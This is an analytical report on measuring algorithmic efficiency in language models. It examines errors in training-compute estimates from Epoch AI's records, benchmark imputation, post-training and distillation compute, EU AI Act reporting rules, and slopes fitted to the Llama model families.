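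The split between data and parameters still affects the halving time, because each date coefficient is divided by a different exponent. The two coefficients add up to 0.040. The halving time would be 8.3 months if that total belonged entirely to data and 14.1 months if it belonged entirely to parameters (own calculation, treating the two parts of the loss as equally large).

Random errors in the token counts lower β_data. Some of the lost effect shifts to the date, and some to the parameter count, because models with more data also tend to be larger. The fit therefore overstates progress in data efficiency. Random errors in the parameter counts likewise lower α_param and cause the fit to overstate progress in parameter efficiency. The published version omits parameter efficiency from its breakdown of progress because the share from parameter efficiency is almost always zero, but that finding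 depends on the least reliable part of the fit.

### The low exponent

Ho and colleagues summarise their fit as loss scaling with compute to the power of about −0.05, while Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of around −0.3. Attenuation could in principle explain the difference.

If measurement error were the whole explanation, the reliability ratio λ would be 0.05/0.3, or 0.17. The sample spans more than eight orders of magnitude, but the recorded spread at a given date is about 1.2 orders of magnitude by the rough estimate above, so the errors would need a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude (own calculation). That is worse than Epoch AI's Speculative grade, even though most of these models have a published size and a named training set. Only missing epochs could cause errors that large, and counting the epochs made the slope on data shallower.

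Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of the data is responsible. On their plot, the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves differ clearly below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²², but have similar slopes in between, where most of the sample lies. Hoffmann's formula supports this, because its exponents apply only to the loss above the minimum. With Hoffmann's constants and the best split between parameters and data, the total loss falls from 3.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 2.1 at 10²², an exponent of −0.055 (own calculation). A model without a minimum has to fit the total loss, so its exponent should be small. However, adding a minimum to the fit hardly changed the exponents, so Ho and colleagues give little weight to its omission. The fitted minimum was about zero, though, which suggests that the data cannot locate it.

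Some attenuation may still be present. The value of −0.05 is about the average of the two fitted exponents. If parameters and data grow together, each rises only with the square root of compute, and the fitted loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.027 (own calculation). That is half of what Hoffmann's formula gives for the same range. A reliability ratio of 0.5 would explain the remaining difference, but the correction would be too large. With compute doubling every six months, the corrected rate would be 0.8 times a year, meaning that algorithms got worse. A ratio of about 0.9 is plausible and gives 2.1 times a year, a halving time of 11 months (own calculation, approximate because the model is not linear).

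The published version's direct comparison of models with similar scores fits with this. Regressing compute on date gave halving times of 11.7 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for models about as good as ALiBi, a variant of the Transformer. Errors in compute do not attenuate the slope of such a regression, and both halving times are longer than the main estimate. But each is based on a handful of models, and the preprint's three comparisons gave halving times ranging from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

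In the preprint, the compute-only fit predicted left-out models far worse than the main fit did, which was a good reason to blame the formula instead of attenuation. But the published table lists average squared errors of 0.055 for the compute-only fit and 0.048 for the main one. The text still describes the compute-only fit as far worse, although the corrected difference is no longer large.

### Selection bias

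Whitfill raises the problem that developers may choose their compute to suit their algorithms. Ho and colleagues' formula cannot account for this because it assumes that all developers have the same algorithms in a given year. The resulting bias would remain even if every developer published exact training logs.

Whitfill measured the possible bias with a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. The simulation set the slope on data to 0.37, as in the controlled experiments. It set true progress in the use of data to 0.45 a year in natural-log units, about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. That rate corresponds to a halving time of 18.5 months. Each model also had a hidden difference in algorithm quality. Whitfill varied the correlation between that quality and dataset size and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each value.

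With a correlation of 0.5, the measured rate was 0.165, a halving time of 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it was 0.93, a halving time of 8.9 months (halving times calculated for this report). The second result is close to the eight-month figure, although true progress in the simulation was half as fast. Whitfill warns against taking the sizes of these effects too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality is assumed to vary.

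Random errors in the dataset sizes would also turn 0.45 into 0.93 if their standard deviation were about 0.6 times the true spread at a given date (own calculation from Whitfill's formula). The regression alone cannot distinguish random error from selection. Random error makes progress look too fast, whereas selection can make it look too slow, though Whitfill does not claim to know which effect selection has in practice.

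### The eight-month figure today

The figure describes how well models from 2012 to 2023, most trained with less than 10²² FLOP, predict the next word in three old collections of text. Others have used it more broadly. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes it as about 3× a year when discussing how much hardware governments would need to monitor.

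Small differences in the halving time produce large differences in the total gain over a long period. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a total gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but note that no gain in their data is even half as large. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of 7,400 times, and one of 6.1 months gives 210,000 times (own calculation). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of about 3,360 times from experiments on individual innovations, but only about 20 times for training runs as small as 10¹⁶ FLOP.

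*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), an essay on Ho's personal website, notes that such fits need a lot of good data and assume a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true. Later estimates are mostly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month figure with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from the prices of open models. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the interval in the published version of Ho and colleagues' study, 1.8 to 25 times a year (own calculation), would include almost any plausible rate.

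## Closed models since GPT-4: compute inferred from leaks and benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues found a parameter count and a training set for most of the models in their sample. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the developers of many leading models have published neither, so outsiders estimate training compute from leaks, remarks by executives and benchmark scores. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave estimates for 25 of them, nine of which were based wholly or partly on benchmark scores (own count).

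### The GPT-4 estimate

In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) pieced together an account of the model from many sources. They reported that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The leaked details that matter most for compute are the size and duration of the training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leaked data suggest around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

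Epoch AI also used hardware and training time, and recorded 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked numbers give about the same result. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 2.05 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the A100 speed that the European Commission uses in an example, the chips could have performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 34% utilisation (own calculation).

If the leak is right, little uncertainty remains. A run of 90 days at 30% utilisation would have used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of 100 days at 50% would have used 3.2 × 10²⁵ (own calculation). But Epoch AI knows the hardware and duration only from second-hand reports, so it grades the figure Speculative, a grade that covers anything from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is hard to believe because it is only about twice GPT-3's compute, and Patel and Wong report that OpenAI wanted to scale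 up 100-fold from GPT-3. The error is probably closer to a factor of 3 than 31, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

The list of large models labels the same estimate "Low-precision" and mostly uses "Speculative" for models with no compute figure. A researcher who takes error bars from the labels should therefore check which set of labels a file uses.

An error in the GPT-4 figure would also affect the records of other models. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the reported figure for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI also estimated Claude 3 Opus's compute from benchmark scores, and supports the estimate by noting that the model used about as much compute as GPT-4. Such errors are correlated, so they do not average out as the sample grows.

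### Revisions and missing figures

Epoch AI's changelog covers changes to its documentation but not to the figures for individual models. The copy of its database on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, gives the date of each record's last change but not the old value. The best way to find revisions is to compare dated pages. In this table, the first column of figures comes from Epoch AI's May 2024 article on compute growth and the second from its mid-2025 list.

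| Model | May 2024 (FLOP) | Mid-2025 (FLOP) | Basis of the later figure | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | leaked hardware and duration | |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | hardware details and test scores | |
| GPT-4o | none | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | test scores | Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | none | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | test scores | cluster size and duration imply 0.9 to 7 × 10²⁶ (own calculation) |
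| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's remarks on cost | Epoch AI's range of 1.1 to 10 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | none | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | comparison with other models | Epoch AI's range of 5 to 20 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | none | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | hardware, duration and xAI's statements | |
| GPT-5 | none | none | | probably below GPT-4.5 |

The GPT-4 and Gemini figures changed only by rounding. This shows that no better information had come out, not that the figures are accurate.

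GPT-4.5 has the largest discrepancy. To estimate its training cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, because it had more evidence for these numbers than for the model's compute in FLOP. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the middle of both ranges gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the figure in the list. Even at the low end of both ranges, the listed figure would be right only if the chips averaged 21% of peak speed (own calculation). The list's explanation of its Claude Opus 4 estimate also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, although the listed figure for Grok-3 is seven times that for GPT-4.5.

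Uncertainty about GPT-4.5's training compute also makes GPT-5's harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI likely used less compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but gives no figure. The upper limit for GPT-5 would be 6.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which GPT-4.5 estimate is used.

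The list also has no figure for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro or three video models. It contains no models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a closed model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI collects the scores of many language models on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the models with known training compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Each test gives one estimate, and Epoch AI records the median.

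A curve fitted to old, inefficient models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models that score at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for models such as o1, which reason at length before answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was too low by a factor of 1.5, and the one for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was too high by a factor of 1.9. The largest error was for DeepSeek-v2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. The test could include only models with known compute, so it may understate the error for closed models.

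The error in the DeepSeek-v2 estimate is an example of the method's circularity. The model was unusually efficient, scoring as well as typical models with 4.6 times its compute. Because the method assigns the same compute to every model with the same score, it overestimated DeepSeek-v2's compute. If DeepSeek had not published its details, a database that relied on the imputed figure would have shown a model of ordinary efficiency.

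If better algorithms have the same effect on scores as more compute, the imputed value in orders of magnitude is

imputed compute = true compute + g × (t − t₀) + r

Here g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, t is the closed model's date, t₀ is the typical date of the models used to fit the curve, and r is how much more efficient the closed model is than others of its date. The right-hand side is effective compute relative to the algorithms of date t₀. The method therefore puts estimates of effective compute in a column meant for actual compute.

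If algorithms improve threefold a year, a typical model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP one year after t₀ has an imputed compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model trained with the same compute is twice as efficient as others of that date, its imputed compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the whole sixfold gain disappears from the efficiency trend. Imputed compute is too low for an inefficient model, as may have happened with GPT-4.5.

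If every compute figure in a sample is imputed from one curve, a regression of performance on compute and date would find no algorithmic progress, because the recorded compute already accounts for the whole score. Mixing imputed and known values causes a smaller error. In the earlier example, nine models reach the same score over four years while the compute required falls 3-fold a year. If the last three figures are imputed from a curve that reflects the algorithms available at the sixth model's date, measured progress falls from 3.0-fold to 2.1-fold a year (own calculation). In a regression on compute and date, this bias runs opposite to the one from random errors in leaked figures, but the two need not cancel.

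Epoch AI did not impute a compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the other models, and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. Its documentation advises researchers to use the database column for the estimation method to exclude imputed values from any analysis that relates benchmark scores to compute. In the March 2026 copy on DataHub, the files for all models and frontier models have that column, but the files for notable and large-scale models do not, so anyone who downloads only one of those two has to read the notes on each record.

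Excluding these estimates removes most of the little data available on some developers. Among OpenAI's models in the list of 33, only GPT-4 would still have an estimate, because those for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all come from test scores. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would remain, since they are based on remarks about cost and comparisons with other models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 are harder to classify because Epoch AI combined test scores with hardware evidence. Excluding them is safer for an efficiency trend, since the scores influenced their estimates to an unknown extent.

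### Compute left out of the count

Even an exact figure for pretraining compute can leave out part of the compute used to build a model. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a newsletter article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers. Since then, developers have used more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. They have also generated more synthetic data and trained smaller models to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation.

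It is unclear how much compute beyond pretraining Epoch AI's figures include. Its documentation keeps fine-tuning separate, but the newsletter article describes its estimates as the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. The March 2026 database copy has a separate column for post-training compute, and its file on frontier models has another for distillation and synthetic data.

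Leaving reinforcement learning out of training-compute estimates made little difference at first. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although Epoch AI was not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA's hardest questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also uses more compute when answering. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so counting only pretraining would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.2 (own calculation).

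Estimates that count only pretraining compute miss more of the total as the share of post-training grows. Epoch AI estimates that most language models before September 2024 used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, and that new post-training methods then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold at the same performance. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The total falls 9.2-fold (own calculation), compared with 10-fold for pretraining alone, so leaving out post-training barely changes the measured gain in this example.

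Compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months while pretraining compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would match pretraining compute after about ten months (own calculation). Epoch AI did not expect reasoning compute to keep growing at that pace for much longer than a year.

Suppose that recorded compute is complete at the start of a two-year period but misses half the total by the end. Recorded compute then falls by a factor of √2 a year relative to true compute. A true efficiency gain of 3 times a year appears as 3 × √2, or about 4.2 times, and the apparent halving time shortens from 7.6 to 5.8 months. Measured compute growth falls by the same factor, from 4.2 to 3.0 times a year. If the missing share reached only a quarter over the two years, measured efficiency would improve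 3.5 times a year. If it reached half within a single year, measured efficiency would improve 6 times that year (own calculation).

Generating synthetic training text with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Omitting it would make the recorded compute too low by a factor of about 1.3 (own calculation). Epoch AI also notes that developers use models to filter and improve existing data, which takes compute that is harder to trace.

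**Teacher models.** The effect can be much larger for distillation. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This is a 33-fold saving if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but including BERT's training makes the total slightly higher than for BERT alone. If the teacher's training compute were divided equally among five such models, the saving for each would be 4.3-fold (own calculation, ignoring the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs).

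The right number depends on the purpose. A company that already has the teacher needs only the compute for the smaller model, but one that starts from nothing has to train the teacher first. Epoch AI leaves open whether to count the compute of a larger model that generates data for a smaller one. The choice affects measured trends because distillation has become more common. A count without teachers would show a growing efficiency gain that partly comes from compute recorded under other models' names or not recorded at all.

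Reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also require compute, and training one may take millions of sample answers. Epoch AI's article gives no figure for their share of total compute, so their effect on a trend is unknown.

### How fast training compute has grown

Errors that change with release date distort measured compute growth as well as measured progress. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.17 per year since 2018, with an 80% interval of 3.74 to 4.62. The sample contains the 63 models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release, excluding fine-tuned versions of earlier models.

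Epoch AI checked the growth in training compute against the components of compute. Each year, the speed of the training chips rose 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the training time 1.53-fold. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, with an interval of 3.58 to 4.93. The results agree partly because Epoch AI often calculates compute from these same three numbers. The check also leaves out the weakest estimates, which are for models with unknown hardware, including those whose compute is inferred only from benchmark scores.

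The product leaves out utilisation, which rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data. Epoch AI considered this trend too weak to include. Including it would make the product grow about 4.7-fold a year (own calculation), slightly above the interval for the direct estimate.

The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples the models 500 times but never changes their compute values. It allows for independent errors, because compute is the outcome in this regression, but not for errors that many recent models share. If the 63 models were spread evenly over six years, tripling the compute of the last one would raise the growth rate only from 4.17 to 4.24 times a year. Doubling the compute of the latest third, which could be necessary if their records left out half the total, would raise it to about 4.9, above the top of the interval. For models with the same dates, the same doubling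 would lower an efficiency trend of 3 times a year to 2.6 (own calculation).

The choice of models can affect the trend as much as errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis found that frontier compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 per year since 2018 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3 with them. DeepMind built these two systems to play Go, and most of their training compute went into simulated games. Epoch AI considers them untypical of modern machine learning, which is reasonable, but excluding them changes the trend more than doubling the compute estimates for the latest third of the records does.

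### What the European Union requires

Developers' own figures would settle many of these questions, and EU law now obliges some developers to calculate them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways, so the same model can have two correct figures. To check whether a model exceeds the threshold, developers count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, with some exceptions. For other models, they count only the compute that directly updated the parameters.

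The guidelines and Epoch AI's two descriptions of its own figures treat several items differently:

| Compute used for | Epoch AI's documentation | Epoch AI's newsletter | EU guidelines, cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | included | included | included |
| Reinforcement learning on the model itself | not mentioned by name; fine-tuning is separate | included | included |
| Generating private synthetic data | not mentioned | excluded | included, with discarded samples |
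| Generating public synthetic data | not mentioned | excluded | excluded |
| Training the teacher model | not mentioned | excluded as an ancillary use, by implication | excluded |
| Training a reward model | not mentioned | excluded as an ancillary use, by implication | excluded |

The EU rules count every operation equally, whatever the number format, and exclude tests of the finished model. A developer may use either the hardware method or the counting method but must document its assumptions.

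An EU figure could not directly replace an estimate in an existing database, because it would include compute for private synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If these used 25% and 20% as much compute as pretraining, the EU count would be 1.45 times the pretraining compute (own calculation). If only recent models had EU figures, their compute would look too high next to older records, and progress would look too slow.

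Consistent figures would still be valuable. If the 30% error allowed by the guidelines is a 90% interval, and compute among models at a given date has a spread of half an order of magnitude, random errors would raise measured progress only from 3.0× to 3.1× a year, compared with 7.0× for Confident records in the same sample (own calculation).

The law does not require developers to make the figures public. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will, and include supporting information. A further paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but the list does not have to include compute. In the guidelines, the Commission also commits to keeping the data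 it obtains through supervision confidential.

A search in October 2026 found no published list or compute figures from these notifications. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training-data summaries.

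## The Llama families: an efficiency rate that rests on one slope

Meta published the size and training data of its Llama models, so outsiders can calculate their training compute far more accurately than that of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses these models to measure how much a model improves with more compute. It then applies that relationship to the leading models of each date, most of them closed, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50.

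### Two steps instead of one regression

The team first put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. It assumed that each model has one capability number, each benchmark has one difficulty number, and a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between them. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best available model has improved by about 0.55 units a year. The fit uses neither compute nor release dates, so errors in compute estimates cannot affect the capability numbers.

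The team then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + q

where C is training compute, k is the gain from a one-unit rise in its natural logarithm, and q (the paper's b) is the model's efficiency. To find k, the team compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same algorithms and data. The average over three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units.

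With k fixed, the team calculated q for each frontier model and fitted a line to q against release date. The line rises by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is about 6.

This avoids two problems of regressing capability on compute and date together. Models in one family have nearly the same date, so the rise of compute over time does not make k harder to estimate. Random errors in the closed models' compute do not bias k toward zero (the attenuation described earlier), because those models are not used to estimate it. These errors only scatter the values of q around the line. An error that drifts with the date still biases the result, as it does in every other design.

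The team also ran the ordinary regression as a check, which gave 20 times a year (7 to 40). The date slope was 0.37, which implies a compute slope of about 0.12, or 73% of the slope within families (own calculation). Attenuation would reduce the slope by this much if every record were graded Likely and true compute had a spread of one order of magnitude at a given date. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples differ and compute and date are hard to separate. The team thinks the result has some merit because it is broadly similar to its others, but the gap between 6 and 20 seems more like a reason to distrust the ordinary regression.

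### How well the compute is known

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the parameters and training tokens of all four models in the first family. The largest has 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper also reports a training speed of about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips, which is about 50% of the chip's peak speed, at the top of the usual range (own calculation).

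*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) allows a fuller check of the second family because it gives the chip-hours for each model size as well as the parameters and tokens. The two sets of figures imply the same compute if the chips averaged between 35% and 43% of peak speed. Using only the chip-hours, and assuming the same utilisation for all four models, gives a value of k within 1% of the one from counting operations (own calculation, assuming capability is exactly linear in the logarithm of compute).

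An error that affects a whole family equally does not change k, because it moves every point sideways by the same distance, but it does change q. If the recorded compute of all four models were twice the true value, each model's q would be too low by k × ln 2, or 0.12 units, which equals about five months of measured progress (own calculation). This would affect the trend only if some of those models were also in the frontier sample.

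Compute records for closed models are much worse. For a Speculative record, an error of one standard deviation shifts q by 0.35 units, more than a year of measured progress. Epoch AI's two sources of evidence on GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of four, and using the higher figure would lower that model's q by 0.23 units, or about nine months of progress (own calculation). Including compute values imputed from benchmarks would also bias the estimated rate of progress towards zero.

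### Why the rate is so sensitive to k

The three Llama families have different slopes, and the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which one the team uses:

| Family supplying the slope | k | Yearly rise in q | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 8 times (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4 times (3 to 6) |
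| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 30 times (20 to 40) |

The intervals account for scatter around the line through q, but not for uncertainty in each family's k. The last column tracks the models with the highest q at each date, for which the team's central estimate is a factor of 9 a year. Underestimating a model's compute raises its q, so this group probably includes a disproportionate number of models whose compute was underestimated.

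A lower k raises the measured gain in two ways. It gives compute less credit for the rise in capability, which leaves more for efficiency, and it makes each remaining unit of capability equivalent to more compute. If frontier capability rises by s units a year and the natural logarithm of compute by δ, then q rises by s − kδ, and

yearly gain = exp(s/k − δ)

The rounded figures in the table imply that s is about 0.60 and δ about 1.67, so compute grew 5.3-fold a year. With k = 0.168, the formula gives a gain of 6.7 times a year, a little above the published 6 because of rounding. If k were 10% lower, the gain would be 10 times a year. Without Llama 3.1, the average k would rise to 0.19 and the gain would fall to 4.4 times a year (own calculation).

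Each family has only four models, so one wrong record can change k noticeably. The next table uses the published parameters and tokens of the first Llama family. It assumes the true capabilities lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.18, which gives a gain of 5.3 times a year, and then changes the compute of one model at a time.

| Model with the error | Compute (FLOP) | k and gain if recorded at twice the true value | k and gain if recorded at half the true value |
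|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0 × 10²² | 0.22, 3.1 times | 0.14, 12 times |
| 13.0 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.18, 4.9 times | 0.15, 9.4 times |
| 32.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.15, 9.3 times | 0.18, 5.0 times |
| 65.2 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.14, 12 times | 0.22, 3.0 times |

*(Own calculation.)*

The effect is smaller in the three-family average. Doubling the recorded compute of the largest model would raise the overall gain from 6.7 to 8.8 times a year, and halving it would lower the gain to 5.3 times (own calculation).

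Published inputs make errors of a factor of two unlikely, but smaller errors are easy to make. Touvron and colleagues report a dataset of roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, while a separate table shows that the two smaller models processed only 1.0 trillion. Using 1.4 trillion for all four models would make k 18% too high and lower the gain based on this family from 5.3 to 3.2 times a year (own calculation).

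If the errors were independent and averaged only 10%, they would lower k by about 1% (own calculation). The Llama compute records therefore probably add little error to the final rate, and the differences between families matter much more.

### Why Llama 3.1 might have a shallow slope

The team is suspicious of the low k for Llama 3.1 but kept the family because it had no strong reason to exclude it. A compute error probably isn't the cause. The family's three main sizes have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, so the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. For an error to have lowered k from 0.19 to 0.12, the largest model's recorded compute would have to be about eight times too high (own calculation).

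Distillation could flatten the slope, because small models trained partly on the output of the largest one would perform better than their own compute suggests. To the team's knowledge, Meta did not do this, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, also describes distillation in this family as minimal.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker noticed that the performance of Llama 3.1 and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 levels off at the largest sizes. They suggest this happens because the models in each family train on the same text, so larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. When they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss according to Hoffmann's formula, a single slope explained 94.9% of the variation, up from 90.6%.

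This may explain the bend at the top but probably not the low average slope, because the four Llama 2 models also shared a dataset, of 2.0 trillion tokens, and that family has the steepest slope of the three. The adjustment would also make the Llama 3.1 slope shallower. Assuming 15 trillion training tokens for each size, the 8-billion-parameter model could have reached its loss with half the compute, while the two larger models were close to the best split between parameters and tokens. The adjustment therefore spreads the models further apart in compute and lowers k by about 13%, or by 30% with Epoch AI's refitted constants (own calculation).

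Extra compute may bring smaller gains at larger scales. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as the largest Llama 2 model, at 8.4 × 10²³ (own calculation). The Llama 3.1 family therefore covers a higher range of compute, closer to that of today's frontier models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also found a better fit when they let the benefit of compute decline with scale. If returns do decline, the Llama 3.1 slope is the most relevant of the three, and the true rate could be closer to 20 than to 6.

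*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, so newer algorithms might make the slope steeper. The newest families show no sign of this. The team estimated k at 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, both lower than for either older Llama family. But these families are all Transformers, and the gap between generations of Transformers may be much smaller than the gap between Transformers and LSTMs.

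Chance could also plausibly explain why the first Llama family's k differs from the other two. If the measured capabilities scatter around the line by 0.05 units (about a month of frontier progress), the 95% interval for that family's k runs from below 0.08 to above 0.28 (own calculation), which easily includes the other two values. More models per family would narrow the interval, but developers rarely train many sizes with the same recipe.

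### Other ways to estimate the slope

Including distilled models let the team add Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family. The average k was 0.1625, and the gain was about 5× per year. In the paper's table for this check, the yearly rises in q seem to be those of the most efficient models, not the most capable ones, because only that reading reproduces the listed gains (own calculation). It would be safer to recalculate the figures from the public code before reusing the table.

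The team also estimated k from all models with compute estimates, without grouping them into families. This gave a k of 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year for the most capable models (1.1 to 6.5) or 3.5 times for the most efficient ones. The team points out that this k is biased upwards, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. Random errors in compute would bias it downwards. The upward bias is probably larger, since 0.22 is above all four family slopes.

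The team uses direct comparisons, which do not depend on k, as a sanity check. Across ten narrow bands of capability, the compute of the models that set new lows fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of 10. The bands overlap, so the ten results are not independent, and some bands contain only a few record-setting models. Among models trained with about the same compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4, somewhat faster than the 0.3 from the main method. The team considers these comparisons less reliable than the main method. All of these checks use the same compute database, so their agreement is weak evidence against errors shared by the estimates for recent closed models.

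### A second estimate from time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies nearly the same method to a different measure of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimates how the horizon grows with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, divides the horizon's yearly growth by that slope, and subtracts the growth in compute. Converted from natural logarithms, the efficiency gain is about 3.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 37.

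The slope comes from limited data. The Qwen horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The interval does allow for uncertainty in the slope, unlike the intervals above for each Llama family.

The time-horizon study, which is based partly on Llama 3.1, estimates an efficiency gain of 3.5 times a year, while the Rosetta estimates give 20 times a year for the same family. The slopes don't explain the difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69). By that conversion, the time-horizon study's slope of 0.454 corresponds to k = 0.12, the same as for Llama 3.1 (own calculation).

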